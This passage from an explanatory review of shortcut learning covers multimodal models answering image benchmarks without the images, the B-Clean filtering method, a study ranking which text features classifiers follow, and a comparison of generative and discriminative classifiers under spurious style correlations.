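| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 49.6% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 63.5% → 44.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a more accurate model can depend more on the image. But the counts don't separate refusals from wrong answers, and GPT-4o's results show how much refusals can matter.

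The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Without images, it kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy across the three benchmarks, well below the reported average. The counts may come from a separate set of runs.

Accuracy without an image also depends on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks. They suggest that the model picks up more hidden clues when it proceeds as if an image were there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model's answer to a question with an image doesn't directly show whether the model used the image. Researchers have to infer this by comparing the answer with the one the model gives without the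 image.

### Can benchmark makers remove the shortcuts?

*MMMU-Pro* tried to address this problem before these tests were run. It removed the questions that text-only models could answer from an older benchmark, added more answer options, and put some questions inside the images. Models did substantially worse on the new version, but the models in the table above still answered 45% to 50% of it correctly without images. Filtering can remove only the questions that the filtering models can answer from the text, and later models may find more clues there.

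Asadi and colleagues propose filtering the questions again for each comparison. Their method, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models gets right without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the models scored 15% to 23% even with the images, about as well as guessing among five options.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models each guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1-0.8^3=49\%$ of the questions, so the filter would remove about half of the benchmark even if its text contained no clues. The filter also tends to leave the harder questions. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the remaining questions are useful only for comparing the models that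 took part in the filtering.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, it beat the leading multimodal models on the held-out test and the average radiologist by more than ten points. Like the results from the hypothesis-only classifiers, this shows how much can be answered from the text alone. It doesn't show that the multimodal models didn't use the X-rays, and they explicitly don't claim that models never use images.

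### Spanish code and English prose

Researchers can also study shortcuts in text by making two features coincide in training. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to classify every training example correctly. To see which feature the classifier had learned, they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted them by language.

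They repeated this with 37 features, from all capitals to lying, which gave 663 workable pairs. For each pair, they measured which feature won in three ways:

- They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to name the class of a passage.
- They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the unchanged model's internal activity, averaged over the whole passage.
- They trained another probe on the activity at the last word-piece of the prompt, just before the model answers.

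They express the result as log-odds, averaged over the two crossed cases. If the classifier favours feature $A$ over feature $B$ by $\Delta$, the odds are $e^\Delta$ to 1. They then gave each feature a single strength, $s$, so that

$$\Delta_{A,B}\approx s_A-s_B.$$

For example, if language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the classifier should follow language with odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier would follow in a new pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for the probe on average activity. Features that run through the whole text, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest.

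The measures disagreed here as well, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the rankings from fine-tuning and from the average-activity probe. The probe at the last word-piece agreed more closely with fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 when the researchers trained it on three other models. Making the weaker feature more obvious, for instance by making every sentence a lie, moved the fine-tuned model towards it by 3.7 units of log-odds on average, but the average-activity probe by only 0.22. Telling the model which feature to look for also helped with fine-tuning but hardly affected that probe. So a probe can mislead researchers about which feature a trained classifier will follow.

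Giving each feature a single strength can't explain all the results. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident, happy passages formed one class and hedged, sad ones the other, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers checked its code only lightly. They thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

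### Classifiers that model the whole text

Most text classifiers are discriminative, which means that they estimate the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates the probability of the whole text under each label, and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Because it has to account for every word, it might be less prone to shortcuts. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is.

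Researchers rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and style. When the style matched the label 90% of the time in training, a discriminative BERT and a generative GPT-2 both reached about 90% overall accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2.

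These figures can't all come from the described test set, in which styles are random, because a model that fails completely on one of four roughly equal groups can score at most about 75% overall. The 90% probably comes from test data with the same mix of styles as the training data. A classifier that used only style would score exactly 90% there, so the overall accuracy would not show that either model used the opinions in the reviews.

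BERT and GPT-2 differ in design and earlier training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the generative method. Kasa and colleagues therefore also compared two small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data, and again the generative one did worse. They argue that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label, including the shortcut, whereas a discriminative one can ignore whatever it doesn't need. In this case, using more of the input made the classifier less reliable.

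A similar pattern appeared in CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are linked to the label "toxic". The generative GPT-2 had a lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. A variant of GPT-2 that took the comment as input and predicted the label as the next word did much better, with a worst-group accuracy of 53% to 54% at the two larger sizes trained from scratch.
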